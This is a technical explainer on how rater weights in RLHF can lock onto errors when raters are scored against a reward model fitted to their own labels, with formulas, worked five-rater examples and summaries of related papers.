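# Scoring raters against a reward model trained on their own labels: how the feedback loop works and how to prevent it

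## How raters are weighted, and where the circle closes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's judgements of their answers. A language model first learns from a large body of text which words tend to follow which, and it reproduces the bad along with the good. In RLHF, people then compare answers, and developers adjust the model to give more of the kind people preferred. The result depends heavily on these comparisons, and the people who make them vary a good deal. Some read closely, while others choose without reading carefully. Some share a habit of judgement, such as a liking for long answers, that leads them all to the same mistake. Developers may therefore want to give more weight to the more accurate people, but these people are hard to identify because nobody has a list of right answers for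 most of the comparisons. Developers always have a model trained on the comparisons, and it is easy to check people against it, but the check is circular because the model learned its answers from those same people.

### Comparisons, scores and rounds

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks the usual procedure into four steps. People rank alternative outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Where several people judged the same output, the developers combine their rankings. They fit a reward model to the rankings, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

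The simplest ranking is a pairwise comparison. A rater (papers also say labeler, annotator or worker) sees a prompt and two responses, A and B, and reports which is better. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, its score. It is typically a language model with one extra layer on top, as Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. Raters supply only choices, never scores, so the developers need a rule that connects the two. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry formula:

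P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference in scores. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and A's probability is 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Each label adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave it. In the example, a rater who chose A adds 0.31 to the total and a rater who chose B adds 1.31, so a label that contradicts the current scores pulls on them harder. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, and nothing else constrains the two scores, the pulls balance at a difference of about 1. The reward model is in this sense a summary of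 what raters said, which the underlying language model extends to responses that no one has rated.

Some methods don't use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), for example, trains the language model, or policy, directly on the comparisons. A response's score is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model, multiplied by a constant. These scores go into the same Bradley–Terry formula, and the trained policy can judge a pair of responses just as a reward model can.

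Training can also run in rounds. The developers collect labels, fit the reward model, update the policy, and send the new policy's responses to the raters. New rounds are useful because the responses change as the policy changes, so old labels cover them less and less well. The developers can also use what they learned about a rater in one round to decide how much that rater counts in the next.

### Reasons for unequal weights

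Preference data contain many bad labels. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, cite an estimate that often between 20 and 40 percent of the pairs in modern datasets may be corrupted or inconsistent, and a finding that ten more percentage points of noise can cost a model tens of points in its win rate against other models. Min and colleagues had people re-examine 100 comparisons that their detection method had flagged in a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and the people judged 47 of them mislabeled. (Those were suspects, so the figure says little about the dataset as a whole.)

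Weighting all raters equally gives the accurate ones too little influence. Suppose one rater is right on 90 percent of items, two others are each right on 60 percent, and their errors are independent. A majority vote of the three is right on about 79 percent, which is worse than the best rater alone. A rater weight sets how much a rater's labels count in training, and it can recover the lost accuracy if more accurate raters get higher weights.

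*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes a way to weight raters without an answer key: ask them the same question again at another time, in another order or in other words, and multiply each rater's contribution to the training loss by how consistent their answers are. This gives less weight to people who answer at random. But a rater who always prefers the longer response still gets full weight, so consistency is a poor measure of accuracy when raters are biased.

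Accuracy assumes that a comparison has a right answer. Coyne points out that this depends on the raters' role. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to new cases or give evidence about some fact, and in both roles they can be wrong. They may also have a kind of authority, as representatives of the public, to decide what the system should do. In that role, disagreement is not a sign of error, and giving the minority a low weight would take away part of its vote. Everything below concerns the first two roles.

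### Hao and Duan's rule

A clean version of accuracy weighting comes from Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*. Their raters report a number between 0 and 1 for each pair, the probability that the first response is the better one. In each round the system combines the reports into a weighted average:

combined preference = Σ (weight of rater i × report of rater i) / Σ (weight of rater i)

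Every rater starts with weight 1. The combined preferences become the training data for one step of DPO. The system then puts the updated policy into service and learns from customers' experience which response of each pair was really preferred, 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Only now does it revise the weights:

w ← w × (1 − α × mean squared error of the rater's reports)

The error is the squared gap between report and realized preference, averaged over the round's prompts, and α is a small step size. Weights never rise under this rule, but an inaccurate rater's weight falls faster. With five raters and a hundred rounds, the step size that Hao and Duan recommend is about 0.12. A rater with a mean squared error of 0.01 then keeps 99.9 percent of their weight after one round, and a rater with an error of 0.49 keeps 94 percent. The difference compounds, and after fifty such rounds the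 weights are 0.94 and 0.05, a ratio of about nineteen to one.

The squared error is meant to keep raters from gaining weight by misreporting. Hao and Duan assume that raters are selfish and will misreport if that increases their total weight over all the rounds. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026), a longer version of the same work, describes a rule that rewards misreporting. It grants weight 1 to reports within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 to reports within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A rater who believes the first response has a 0.6 probability of being preferred can expect a weight of 0.3 from reporting 0.6, but 0.6 from reporting 0.8.

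Squared error removes the incentive to misreport. If a rater believes that the first response will win with probability b and reports q, the expected error is (q − b)² + b(1 − b). The report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when q equals b. For a belief of 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected error of 0.21, while reporting 1 gives 0.30. Hao and Duan conclude that their mechanism is truthful, meaning that no rater gains by misreporting, either in the current round or over the whole run.

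The conclusion holds for raters who care only about their own weight. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) disputes this kind of assumption, arguing that people who bother to manipulate a system want to change what the final policy does. A smaller gap is that the proof covers only a rater's own weight, but their influence on the average is their share of the total weight, which also depends on the other raters' weights.

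Hao and Duan also bound the regret, which is the total squared error of the weighted average over T rounds minus that of the best single rater in hindsight. If one rater is always right and the rest are far off, a plain average repeats the same error every round, and its regret grows in proportion to T. The new rule keeps regret below 3√(T ln N / 2) for N raters, so the regret per round shrinks toward zero as T grows.

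The proof tracks the sum of all the weights. This sum falls quickly in any round in which the raters with large weights do badly, but it never falls below the weight of the best rater, which shrinks slowly because that rater errs little. Together, these facts limit the regret to ln N / α + 9αT / 8, where α is the step size. Increasing α reduces the first term and increases the second, and the recommended value, (2/3)√(2 ln N / T), makes them equal.

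For five raters and a hundred rounds, the bound on regret is about 27, or 0.27 per round, on a scale where a round's error cannot exceed 1. That is a weak guarantee for what would be almost two years of weekly training, and lowering it to 0.027 per round takes 10,000 rounds. This is a worst-case figure, so the true regret may be far smaller. But regret is measured against the best single rater, who shares any bias that all the raters have.

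The 2024 experiment used DPO to train a model to summarize Reddit posts, but a random generator supplied both the raters' preferences and the realized ones, so it checks the algebra more than it tests the method on people. With five simulated raters, 100 rounds and 50 prompts a round, the weights came to match the order of the raters' accuracy. With 100 raters, the regret per round declined toward zero, while it stayed high for plain averaging and for taking the median report. In the 2026 paper, Hao and Duan added recorded data. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to detect whether a radio channel is busy, over 20 rounds of 20,000 examples each, and their rule beat all five alternatives. The "raters" in that dataset are radio receivers with noisy measurements, so the result doesn't show how well the rule would work with humans who compare two pieces of prose.

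### What takes the place of the outcome

All of this depends on the realized preference, which comes from customers after the raters have reported and which no rater influences. The 2024 paper leaves open how a company would learn which response in each pair its customers preferred. The 2026 version is more specific but covers fewer cases. Its prompts have answers that physical conditions determine, such as whether a certain road was congested at 5:30, and traffic sensors later provide the check. California has nearly 40,000 of these sensors in its road surfaces. Sensors can't record which of two explanations of a tax rule was clearer, and Hao and Duan say that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks offer no such verification.

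A developer who wants to use the update rule but has no outcomes needs another reference to put in the formula. A reference is whatever a rater's label is checked against, and four kinds are available.

| Reference | Where the answer comes from | Does it depend on the same raters? |
|---|---|---|
| Gold label | Designers or experts settle the item on their own | No |
| Observed outcome | Later events, such as customers' experience or a sensor reading | No |
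| Other raters | Labels that several people gave to the same item | Yes, on the group, and on the rater's own label if the count includes it |
| Reward model | Scores fitted to the training labels | Yes, on everyone in the training data, normally including the rater under test |

Gold labels take expert time and outcomes come late or never (both are discussed later as remedies), so raters are usually compared with other raters instead. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each rater's reliability from the raters' own votes, then gives a comparison less weight in the DPO loss when reliable raters disagree about it. Community Notes, where users of X rate one another's fact-checking notes, is similar. Its documentation page *contributor scores* defines a rater's helpfulness by how closely their ratings match the status that notes eventually reached,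 which reflects a consensus among raters. A group of raters can all be wrong together, but their votes are visible, and the developers can exclude a rater's own vote when judging that rater.

The reward model is the most convenient of the four because it has a score for every pair, including pairs that only one person rated. But the circle closes here, because the labels and weights produce the model, and the model's score then replaces the outcome in setting the weights for the next fit. Suppose the model scores A above B because most raters liked A's length, while customers would have preferred B. A rater who reported 0.9 for A has a squared error of 0.81 against the customers and 0.01 against the model. For a rater who reported 0.2, the errors are 0.04 and 0.64. When the model replaces the customers, the same formula therefore takes weight from the second rater, who was right about what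 customers would prefer.

Other people make this replacement when the outcome is missing, but Hao and Duan do not propose it, and their guarantees do not carry over to it. Their 2026 paper does allow for a faulty reference. If verification is wrong with probability at most ε, the regret per round rises by no more than 2ε. But this result requires the faults to be independent of the raters' reports, and a reward model's faults come largely from those reports. The proof of truthfulness also no longer holds, since a rater can now gain by guessing the model's output.

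Published methods contain a softer form of the same loop. *RE-PO*, by Cao and colleagues, uses the policy under training and the rater's current reliability to compute the probability that each label is correct. These probabilities determine how strongly each label trains the policy, and their average over all of a rater's labels becomes that rater's new reliability.

*am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) does something comparable for the public "arenas" where people vote between two chatbots' answers. It fits a score for each chatbot and an ability for each rater to the same votes, and a higher ability means closer agreement with the overall ranking. Raters below a threshold can receive a warning or lose their votes. Reversing the whole ranking and the sign of every ability would fit the votes equally well, so *am-ELO* chooses between the two by requiring the abilities to add up to one.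 This amounts to assuming that most raters label responsibly, which the votes themselves cannot confirm.

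## What a rater's agreement with the model measures

A rater's agreement score is the share of their labels that match the reward model's predictions. If the model were always right, the score would equal the rater's accuracy. Real reward models make mistakes, so the score also depends on how often the model is right and on whether the rater and model err on the same items. A short formula separates these effects and gives the exact condition under which a less accurate rater outscores a more accurate one.

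### The agreement formula

Suppose each comparison has a right answer, and the rater and the model each pick one response. They agree when both pick the better response or both pick the worse one. Let a be the rater's accuracy and m the model's. If their errors were independent, both would be right on a share am of the comparisons and both would be wrong on a share (1 − a)(1 − m).

Errors often cluster, however, and the covariance of the two parties' correctness measures by how much:

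C = (share of items on which both are right) − am

C is zero when the errors fall independently, positive when rater and model tend to fail together, and negative when they tend to fail on different items. With a and m held constant, any clustering that adds C to the share where both are right must add the same C to the share where both are wrong. It therefore counts twice:

agreement = am + (1 − a)(1 − m) + 2C

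Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, derive the same relation in terms of errors: agreement is 1 minus the two error rates plus twice the rate at which both err. If the observers are independent, the rate at which both err is the product of their error rates. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use the agreement expected from independent observers as a baseline when they compare the mistakes of people and image classifiers. Two independent observers who are each right 95 percent of the time agree on 90.5 percent of items, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out, so high agreement doesn't prove that observers share errors.

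### When the ranking comes out right

If C is zero for every rater, the formula simplifies to (1 − m) + a(2m − 1). As long as the model is right more than half the time, a more accurate rater gets a higher score. With a model that is right on 70 percent of items, the score is 0.3 + 0.4a, so a rater with accuracy 0.9 scores 0.66 and one with accuracy 0.7 scores 0.58.

The two raters are ranked correctly, but a 20-point difference in their accuracy becomes an 8-point difference in agreement. Telling them apart takes roughly ten times as many labels as it would with an answer key. At m = ½ every rater scores ½, so the score can't distinguish them, and below ½ the best raters rank last. The agreement rate can't be used to tell whether m is above or below ½, just as the votes in *am-ELO* fit a ranking and its reverse equally well.

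There is decent evidence that agreement indicates accuracy under favorable conditions. *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (2019) tests a similar measure, how closely one person's decisions match other people's. This measure predicted accuracy in data on breast and skin cancer diagnosis, geopolitical forecasting and general knowledge.

The best evidence on using reward models as the reference comes from *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024). They checked the labels in Anthropic's public preference dataset against eight highly ranked reward models. For about a quarter of the labels, at most three of the eight models agreed with the original rater. Three new annotators then judged 160 of the pairs again, and they agreed with the original label more often when more of the models had. But Yeh and colleagues chose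 outside models because they thought models trained on the dataset itself were more likely to overfit its errors and biases. Their result therefore supports checking labels against outside models, and a developer who scores raters against their own reward model can't rely on it.

### When a worse rater scores higher

Take two raters, the first more accurate than the second, with accuracies a₁ and a₂ and covariances C₁ and C₂. Subtracting one agreement formula from the other shows that the less accurate rater gets the higher score whenever

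C₂ − C₁ > (a₁ − a₂)(m − ½)

The right-hand side is the more accurate rater's lead in accuracy multiplied by m − ½. Since m − ½ can't exceed ½, the lead counts for at most half its size. If the model is 70 percent accurate, an extra covariance of 0.02 cancels a lead of ten percentage points. If it is 55 percent accurate, 0.005 cancels the same lead. Only differences in covariance matter, because shared error that is equal for all raters raises every score by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking.

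An example with five raters shows how far the scores can go wrong. All five label every item, and an equal-weight majority vote stands in for the reward model. Three raters share a bias, such as a preference for longer responses. They are right on the 70 percent of items that are ordinary and wrong on the other 30 percent, where the bias favors the worse response. The other two raters are careful, and each is right 90 percent of the time on both kinds of item. The three biased raters always vote alike, so they win every vote, and the model is right on the same 70 percent of items as they are.

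| Raters | True accuracy | Agreement from independent errors | Added by shared error (2C) | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three biased | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Two careful | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.66 |

The biased raters' covariance with the model is 0.7 − 0.49 = 0.21. The careful raters' covariance is zero, because they are equally accurate where the model is right and where it is wrong. A difference of 0.04 between the two covariances would have been enough to reverse the raters' order, and the actual difference is about five times that. If the raters report only 0 or 1, their squared error in Hao and Duan's rule is 1 minus their agreement with the reference. Using the model as the reference instead of the true answers lowers this error from 0.30 to 0 for a biased rater and raises it from 0.10 to 0.34 for a careful one.

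All of the distortion comes from items that the model gets wrong. On the others, a rater earns credit for being right, as they should. Where the model is wrong they earn credit for being wrong, and so

agreement − a = (1 − m)(1 − 2r)

where r is the rater's accuracy on the items the model gets wrong. The biased raters are never right on those items, which adds 0.30 to their score. The careful ones are right on 90 percent of them and lose 0.24. This is an awkward property in a score that decides whose labels count, since these are the items on which the model most needs correcting.

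A rater who is more accurate than the model can't agree with it on every item, even if the model makes all the same mistakes as the rater. Agreement is at most 1 minus the difference between their accuracies, a bound that appears in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025). In the example, a careful rater could score at most 0.80, and a perfect rater would score exactly 0.70, the model's own accuracy.

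Correcting for chance agreement doesn't help identify the better rater. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement expected by chance and rescales the rest so that perfect agreement gives 1. Geirhos and colleagues apply it to whether each party was right or wrong, and *More Accurate, Less Human* shows that kappa then equals 2C divided by 1 minus the expected agreement. Accuracy no longer contributes directly, so kappa measures only the shared error. In the example, it is 1 for the biased raters and 0 for the careful ones. This makes kappa useful for studying whether two observers make the same mistakes, which is what Geirhos and colleagues wanted.

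### How large shared errors are in practice

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) observed the same distortion with language models in both roles. They took 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, counting another model's answer as correct if it matched the judge's. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

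Shared mistakes explain the inflation. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with one third if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. The problem is worse in a pairwise comparison, which has only one wrong answer, so a rater and a model that are both wrong always agree.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, report figures that fit the reversal condition directly. They had language models judge 400 preference pairs with trusted answers. Five small open-weight models were right 66 percent of the time on average, and six frontier models, the most capable commercial ones, were right 89 percent of the time. The small models' errors had an average correlation of 0.20 with one another but only 0.07 with the frontier models' errors. Multiplying each correlation by the standard deviations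 of the two sets of errors gives covariances of about 0.045 and 0.010.

Suppose a developer used one of the small models as the reference. Another small model would agree with it on about 64.1 percent of pairs, and a frontier model on about 64.6 percent. The frontier model would be 23 points more accurate, but its agreement would be only half a point higher. These figures are rough because they use group averages, and a difference that small could easily be reversed for particular judges.

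More accurate judges also make correlated errors. Three frontier models from different companies were each right on 91 to 93 percent of the pairs, yet their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers coincided.

In these cases, machines are judging other machines, and human raters may share fewer errors with a model. In the image experiments of Geirhos and colleagues, people made the same mistakes as one another far more often than chance would predict, while the overlap between people and classifiers was close to chance in two of the three tests. Unlike those classifiers, a reward model learns from the people it is compared with. It can pick up their errors in two ways, which call for different treatment.

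### The rater's own label inside the fit

Training a model on a rater's labels pulls its predictions toward those labels. Suppose three raters label each item by flipping a coin, and the model predicts their majority vote. A rater is in the minority only when the other two both flip the opposite side, which happens a quarter of the time. The rater therefore matches the model on 75 percent of items, even though every label is random. In the formula, independent errors would give an agreement of 0.50, and twice the covariance of 0.125 adds the other 0.25.

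The effect fades as more people label the same item. When 101 people guess on an item, each matches the majority about 54 percent of the time. The effect is strongest when each pair has a single label and the model is flexible enough to memorize the training data. The model then agrees with every label, including the guesses, so the agreement score carries no information.

For least squares, the method that fits a line or plane by minimizing squared errors, there is an exact expression for the effect. A label's leverage is the amount by which the model's prediction for that item moves when the label moves by one unit. It lies between 0 and 1. A residual is the gap between a label and its prediction, and the online statistics notes *4.2 Residuals* give an identity that can be written as

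in-sample residual = leave-one-out residual × (1 − leverage)

A label's in-sample residual is its difference from the prediction of a model fitted to all the labels, and its leave-one-out residual is its difference from the prediction of a model fitted without it. Suppose three raters label one item 1, 0 and 0, and the model predicts their average, 1/3. Each label has a leverage of 1/3. The first rater's in-sample residual is 2/3. Without that rater's label, the model would predict 0, so the leave-one-out residual is 1. Squaring makes the difference larger, since the rater's squared error is 0.44 with their own label in the fit and 1 without it.

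In ordinary regression the leverages add up to the number of parameters, so with 100 parameters and 1,000 labels the average is 0.1. At that leverage, including a label in the training data shrinks the model's disagreement with it by only a tenth. As the number of parameters approaches the number of labels, average leverage approaches 1 and the residuals approach zero. Reward models are neural networks with a different loss function, so the identity holds for them only approximately, but training on a label still moves their predictions toward it.

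Leverage also differs between raters. Someone who is almost alone in labeling legal questions has more leverage than someone who labels everyday requests along with hundreds of others, so equally large mistakes look smaller when the first rater makes them. If the model is a weighted average of the labels on an item, each label's leverage is its share of the total weight. A rater with a large weight is therefore scored more leniently, which matters once the scores start to change the weights.

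### A bias that many raters share

A held-out model, fitted without the labels it is used to judge, removes the effect of leverage but does much less to correct for a bias that other raters share. Suppose that in the five-rater example, each rater is judged by a majority vote of the other four, with a coin flip to settle ties. A biased rater's score falls from 1.00 to about 0.88, because the two careful raters can now tie some votes. A careful rater's score stays at 0.66, because the three biased raters still outvote the one remaining careful rater. The biased raters still lead by more than 20 points, even though the vote used to judge each rater excludes that rater's own labels.

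Training a fresh model on the same data has a similar weakness. In *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) estimated a classifier's accuracy without correct labels by comparing it with a second "check" model. They observed that a check model trained on the same data is usually right where the first model is right, but may also repeat the first model's mistakes, in which case the agreement rate overstates accuracy.

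Instructions, as well as shared taste, can give raters a common bias. Ghafouri and colleagues, in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developers meant something else. If many raters do this, the reward model will learn their interpretation and score them higher for sharing it. Unreliable answers don't necessarily cancel out either. In two preference datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' inconsistency leaned in particular directions, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6 percent of cases. The change may partly reflect real differences of opinion, but it is too large to assume that the errors average out.

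Hiring more raters of the same kind has limited benefit because their errors are correlated. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a group is equivalent to with the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Their main group had ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, which makes it equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, the number would stay below five however many judges were added. It describes how precisely the group's average error rate can be estimated and doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

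Which raters are in the majority matters more. If a careful rater replaces one of the three biased raters in the example, the vote becomes about 92 percent accurate, and the careful raters correctly score higher than the biased ones (0.88 versus 0.78). Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, found a comparable dependence in people. He paired participants who never interacted and took the answer of whichever one was more confident. On a perceptual task, this was generally more accurate than the better individual, but less accurate when most participants were wrong, because confidence followed the consensus rather than the truth. Agreement with a model fitted to the majority has the same weakness.

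A developer who has the right answers for even a modest sample of items can detect shared error. If two judges are each right at least half the time and their errors are independent, they can't agree with each other more often than either agrees with the right answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found such excess agreement when it compared language models with decision models, another kind of judge, from two vendors. Overly literal reading, unstated conventions in the rubric, similar training and disagreement among the human raters could each have contributed, but the data could not separate their effects.

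Without any known right answers, agreement rates alone cannot separate raters' accuracy from their shared errors. Platanios and colleagues show that each rater's accuracy can be calculated exactly from agreement rates when there are three raters with independent errors and better-than-chance accuracy. If the errors may be dependent, every group of raters adds an unknown, the rate at which all its members err together. Five raters then have 31 unknown error rates but only 26 agreement rates, one for each group of two or more. Infinitely many combinations of accuracy and shared error fit the same labels, and a developer can choose among them only by adding an assumption or finding out some of the right answers.

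## How early errors become fixed in the weights

An error in the first reward model can persist when raters' scores set their weights and those weights shape the next model. If nobody acts on the scores, ranking the wrong raters first does little harm. Lock-in is the state in which the model's error and the rater weights sustain each other. A few rounds of arithmetic show how a system becomes locked in and how hard this is to reverse.

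### Ten rounds with five raters

This example uses the three biased and two careful raters from before, with equal starting weights. After every round, Hao and Duan's rule multiplies each rater's weight by 1 − α × error. Here α is 0.5, which is larger than they recommend but makes the changes visible within a few rounds. A weighted vote stands in for the reward model, and each round has enough items for every rater to perform at their average.

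When raters are scored against their own vote, each of the three biased raters has an error of 0 and each of the two careful raters has an error of 0.34. The biased raters keep all their weight, while a careful rater keeps 83 percent of its weight each round and has 16 percent of its starting weight after ten rounds. The careful raters' share of the total weight falls from 40 percent to about 9 percent. When raters are scored against true outcomes, a careful rater keeps 95 percent of its weight each round and a biased rater keeps 85 percent. The two careful raters then outweigh the three biased ones after four rounds and hold about 67 percent of the total after ten.

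| Careful pair's share of the weight | Model as reference | True outcomes | Model for ten rounds, then outcomes | Outcomes for four rounds, then model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| After 4 rounds | 24% | 51% | 24% | 51% |
| After 10 rounds | 9% | 67% | 9% | 64% |
| After 20 rounds | 2% | 86% | 24% | 81% |
| After 31 rounds | 0.2% | 95% | 52% | 92% |

When raters are scored against the model, the vote's accuracy stays at 70 percent in every round. The reweighting makes no verdict worse, because the biased raters were already winning every vote, but the averaged labels show less and less of the disagreement. When both careful raters oppose the other three, the weighted average of the labels initially gives the careful raters' choice a probability of 0.40. After ten rounds that probability is 0.09, and a model trained on these averages would treat a disputed comparison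 as nearly settled.

Late correction is slow because the weights retain the effects of earlier rounds. Undoing each round of scoring against the model takes about 1.7 rounds of scoring against outcomes. A developer who switches to outcomes after ten rounds against the model needs about 21 more before the careful pair outweighs the others, compared with four from a fresh start. After fifty rounds against the model, it would take 88. With a smaller α, the pair's share still falls, but more slowly. At the recommended 0.12, it reaches 9 percent after about 45 rounds.

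### The threshold at half the weight

If a third careful rater replaces one of the biased ones, the careful raters have the higher agreement scores (0.88 versus 0.78), and the same loop raises their combined share of the weight from 60 to 72 percent in ten rounds. After thirteen rounds, each careful rater has more than twice the weight of a biased one. Any two careful raters can then outvote the other three raters combined, and the vote's accuracy rises from 92 to 97 percent. The weighting has improved the model even though the developer has added no outside information.

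Which raters gain weight depends on who already holds more than half of it. In the original group, the vote matches the biased raters' verdict on every item as long as they hold the majority of the weight. If the two careful raters hold it, the vote matches their verdict whenever they agree, and the other three only break ties between them. The vote is then right on 94 percent of items. A careful rater agrees with it on 91 percent of items and a biased rater on 75 percent, so each further round gives the careful pair more weight.

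The reversal condition from the agreement formula stops holding at the same point. It is easily met while the careful pair is below half. Above half, a reversal would require the biased raters' covariance with the model to exceed the careful raters' by almost 0.09, but the actual difference is less than 0.01.

The same five people can therefore produce either of two self-sustaining results. The last column of the table ends well because four rounds of true outcomes bring the careful pair to just over half of the total weight, and the model can then serve as the reference. The same four rounds would accomplish little after ten bad ones. A developer who can obtain only a limited number of outcomes gets more from them at the start, before the model has influenced the weights.

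The boundary is this sharp only because the biased raters always vote alike and a vote has to fall on one side or the other. A neural reward model generalizes across pairs, so its predictions change more gradually as the weights shift.

### Raters with signed trust

The most detailed experiments on this kind of loop use simulated raters, and they find a similar boundary. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, present TriTrust-PBRL, a method for training simulated robots on comparisons between short stretches of behavior. It fits one reward model for everyone and one trust value per rater to the same labels, using an extended Bradley–Terry formula:

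P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(rater's trust × (score of A − score of B))

With a trust of 1, this is the ordinary formula. With a trust of 0, it gives each option a probability of 0.5 whatever the scores are, so the rater's labels have no effect on the model. With a negative trust, it predicts that the rater will tend to pick the worse option. If A leads by 2 points, a rater with a trust of 1 picks A with probability 0.88, and a rater with a trust of −1 picks it with probability 0.12. Labels from a rater with negative trust therefore count in reverse, which recovers information from consistently wrong raters that down-weighting would discard.

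Training adjusts each trust value by gradient descent, which moves it a small step in whichever direction reduces the loss. Let y be 1 if the rater chose A and 0 if they chose B. The slope of the loss with respect to the rater's trust is

Σ (predicted probability of A − y) × (score of A − score of B)

summed over the rater's comparisons. Suppose A leads by 1 point and the rater's trust is 0.5, so the predicted probability of A is 0.62. If the rater chose A, the slope is −0.38 and trust rises. If the rater chose B, the slope is 0.62 and trust falls. Over many labels, raters who usually side with the model gain trust, raters who answer at random drift toward zero, and raters who usually oppose the model go negative. Hosseini and colleagues prove these directions only for the average update with the reward model held fixed. In real training the model changes at the same time.

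Every term of the slope contains the model's score difference, so trust measures agreement with the model, much as the agreement score does. If the model reversed the true ranking, reliable raters would lose trust and raters who contradict the true ranking would gain it.

Nobody can tell from the labels whether this has happened, because the formula depends only on the product of trust and score difference, which stays the same if every score and every trust value changes sign. For example, a trust of 1 with a difference of 2 predicts the same choices as a trust of −1 with a difference of −2. As with the votes in *am-ELO*, collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help.

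An identifiability theorem states what the labels can determine. It has two conditions, both limited to raters whose trust isn't zero. A chain of compared pairs must connect every item to every other. A chain must also connect the raters, with each link a pair that two of them both compared and whose scores differ. Any two solutions that fit the labels equally well are then related by

new score = a × old score + b, and new trust = old trust / a

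for some number b and some a other than zero. The proof starts from the product. It must be the same in both solutions, so each rater's score differences can change only by a constant factor. Two raters who judged the same pair must have the same factor, and the chains extend it to everyone. The constant b is harmless because preferences depend only on differences. TriTrust-PBRL also divides all trust values by the largest one, ignoring signs, which leaves only a = 1 or a = −1. The last ambiguity is the serious one, since the wrong sign trains the robot to do the opposite of what people wanted.

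### The early majority and the arbitrary start

The labels don't determine the sign, so it depends on the course of training. In TriTrust-PBRL, all raters start with equal trust, and the reward model initially scores everything zero. Because the scores don't differ, the first step leaves the trust values unchanged and fits the model to all the labels equally. If most raters are reliable, this step moves the model in the right direction, and the trust values then follow the model.

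Hosseini and colleagues compared this zero start with a large random start, in which the model ranks the items arbitrarily before it sees any labels. Four simulated raters each labeled 256 pairs that no other rater saw. Reliable raters tended to choose the better option, adversarial raters tended to choose the worse one, and noisy raters chose at random. A run counted as correct if the learned reward correlated with the true reward above 0.5. The table shows the share of correct runs over 200 random seeds.

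| Raters | Large random start | Zero start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 noisy | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 62.5% | 0% |

The zero start always follows the majority, even when the majority is wrong. In the last row, the one reliable rater ends up with negative trust, so the method reverses the only labels it should have kept.

Hosseini and colleagues explain the results with the large random start by saying that trust goes to whichever raters happen to agree with the initial ranking. That should produce the right answer about half the time, but the rates are well below half when most raters are reliable and above half when most are adversarial. The training settings may explain why. A random ranking contradicts about half of each rater's labels, so every rater's trust value falls at first. The unscaled values start at 0.01, and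 a rough calculation puts the expected first drop at about 0.04. That would immediately make them all negative, and the model would then learn the reverse of every rater's labels.

Results from varying the size of the random initial score differences also fit this account. When the typical difference was at most 0.5, about what a standard small neural network produces, mixtures with more reliable raters than adversarial ones reached the correct result at least 92 percent of the time. At 1.4, the size used in the table, the rates fell to between 13 and 35 percent. An ordinary starting point may therefore be safe, but a developer who continues training last month's reward model starts with large score differences.

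Hosseini and colleagues then tested all 66 possible mixtures of ten reliable, noisy and adversarial raters, with 100 seeds each. From the zero start, about 99 percent of runs were correct when reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones. When the two were tied, results were close to chance, and when there were more adversarial raters, the model ended up reversed. Noisy raters mattered little except near a tie. From the large random start, only about 57 percent of runs were correct on average when reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones, and no such mixture reached 90 percent.

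These experiments separate two kinds of lock-in. In the first, the system locks onto the early majority, so every run ends in the same place and the result is as good as that majority. In the second, the result depends on an arbitrary starting point, so runs on the same labels can end in opposite places. Starting from zero prevents only the second kind.

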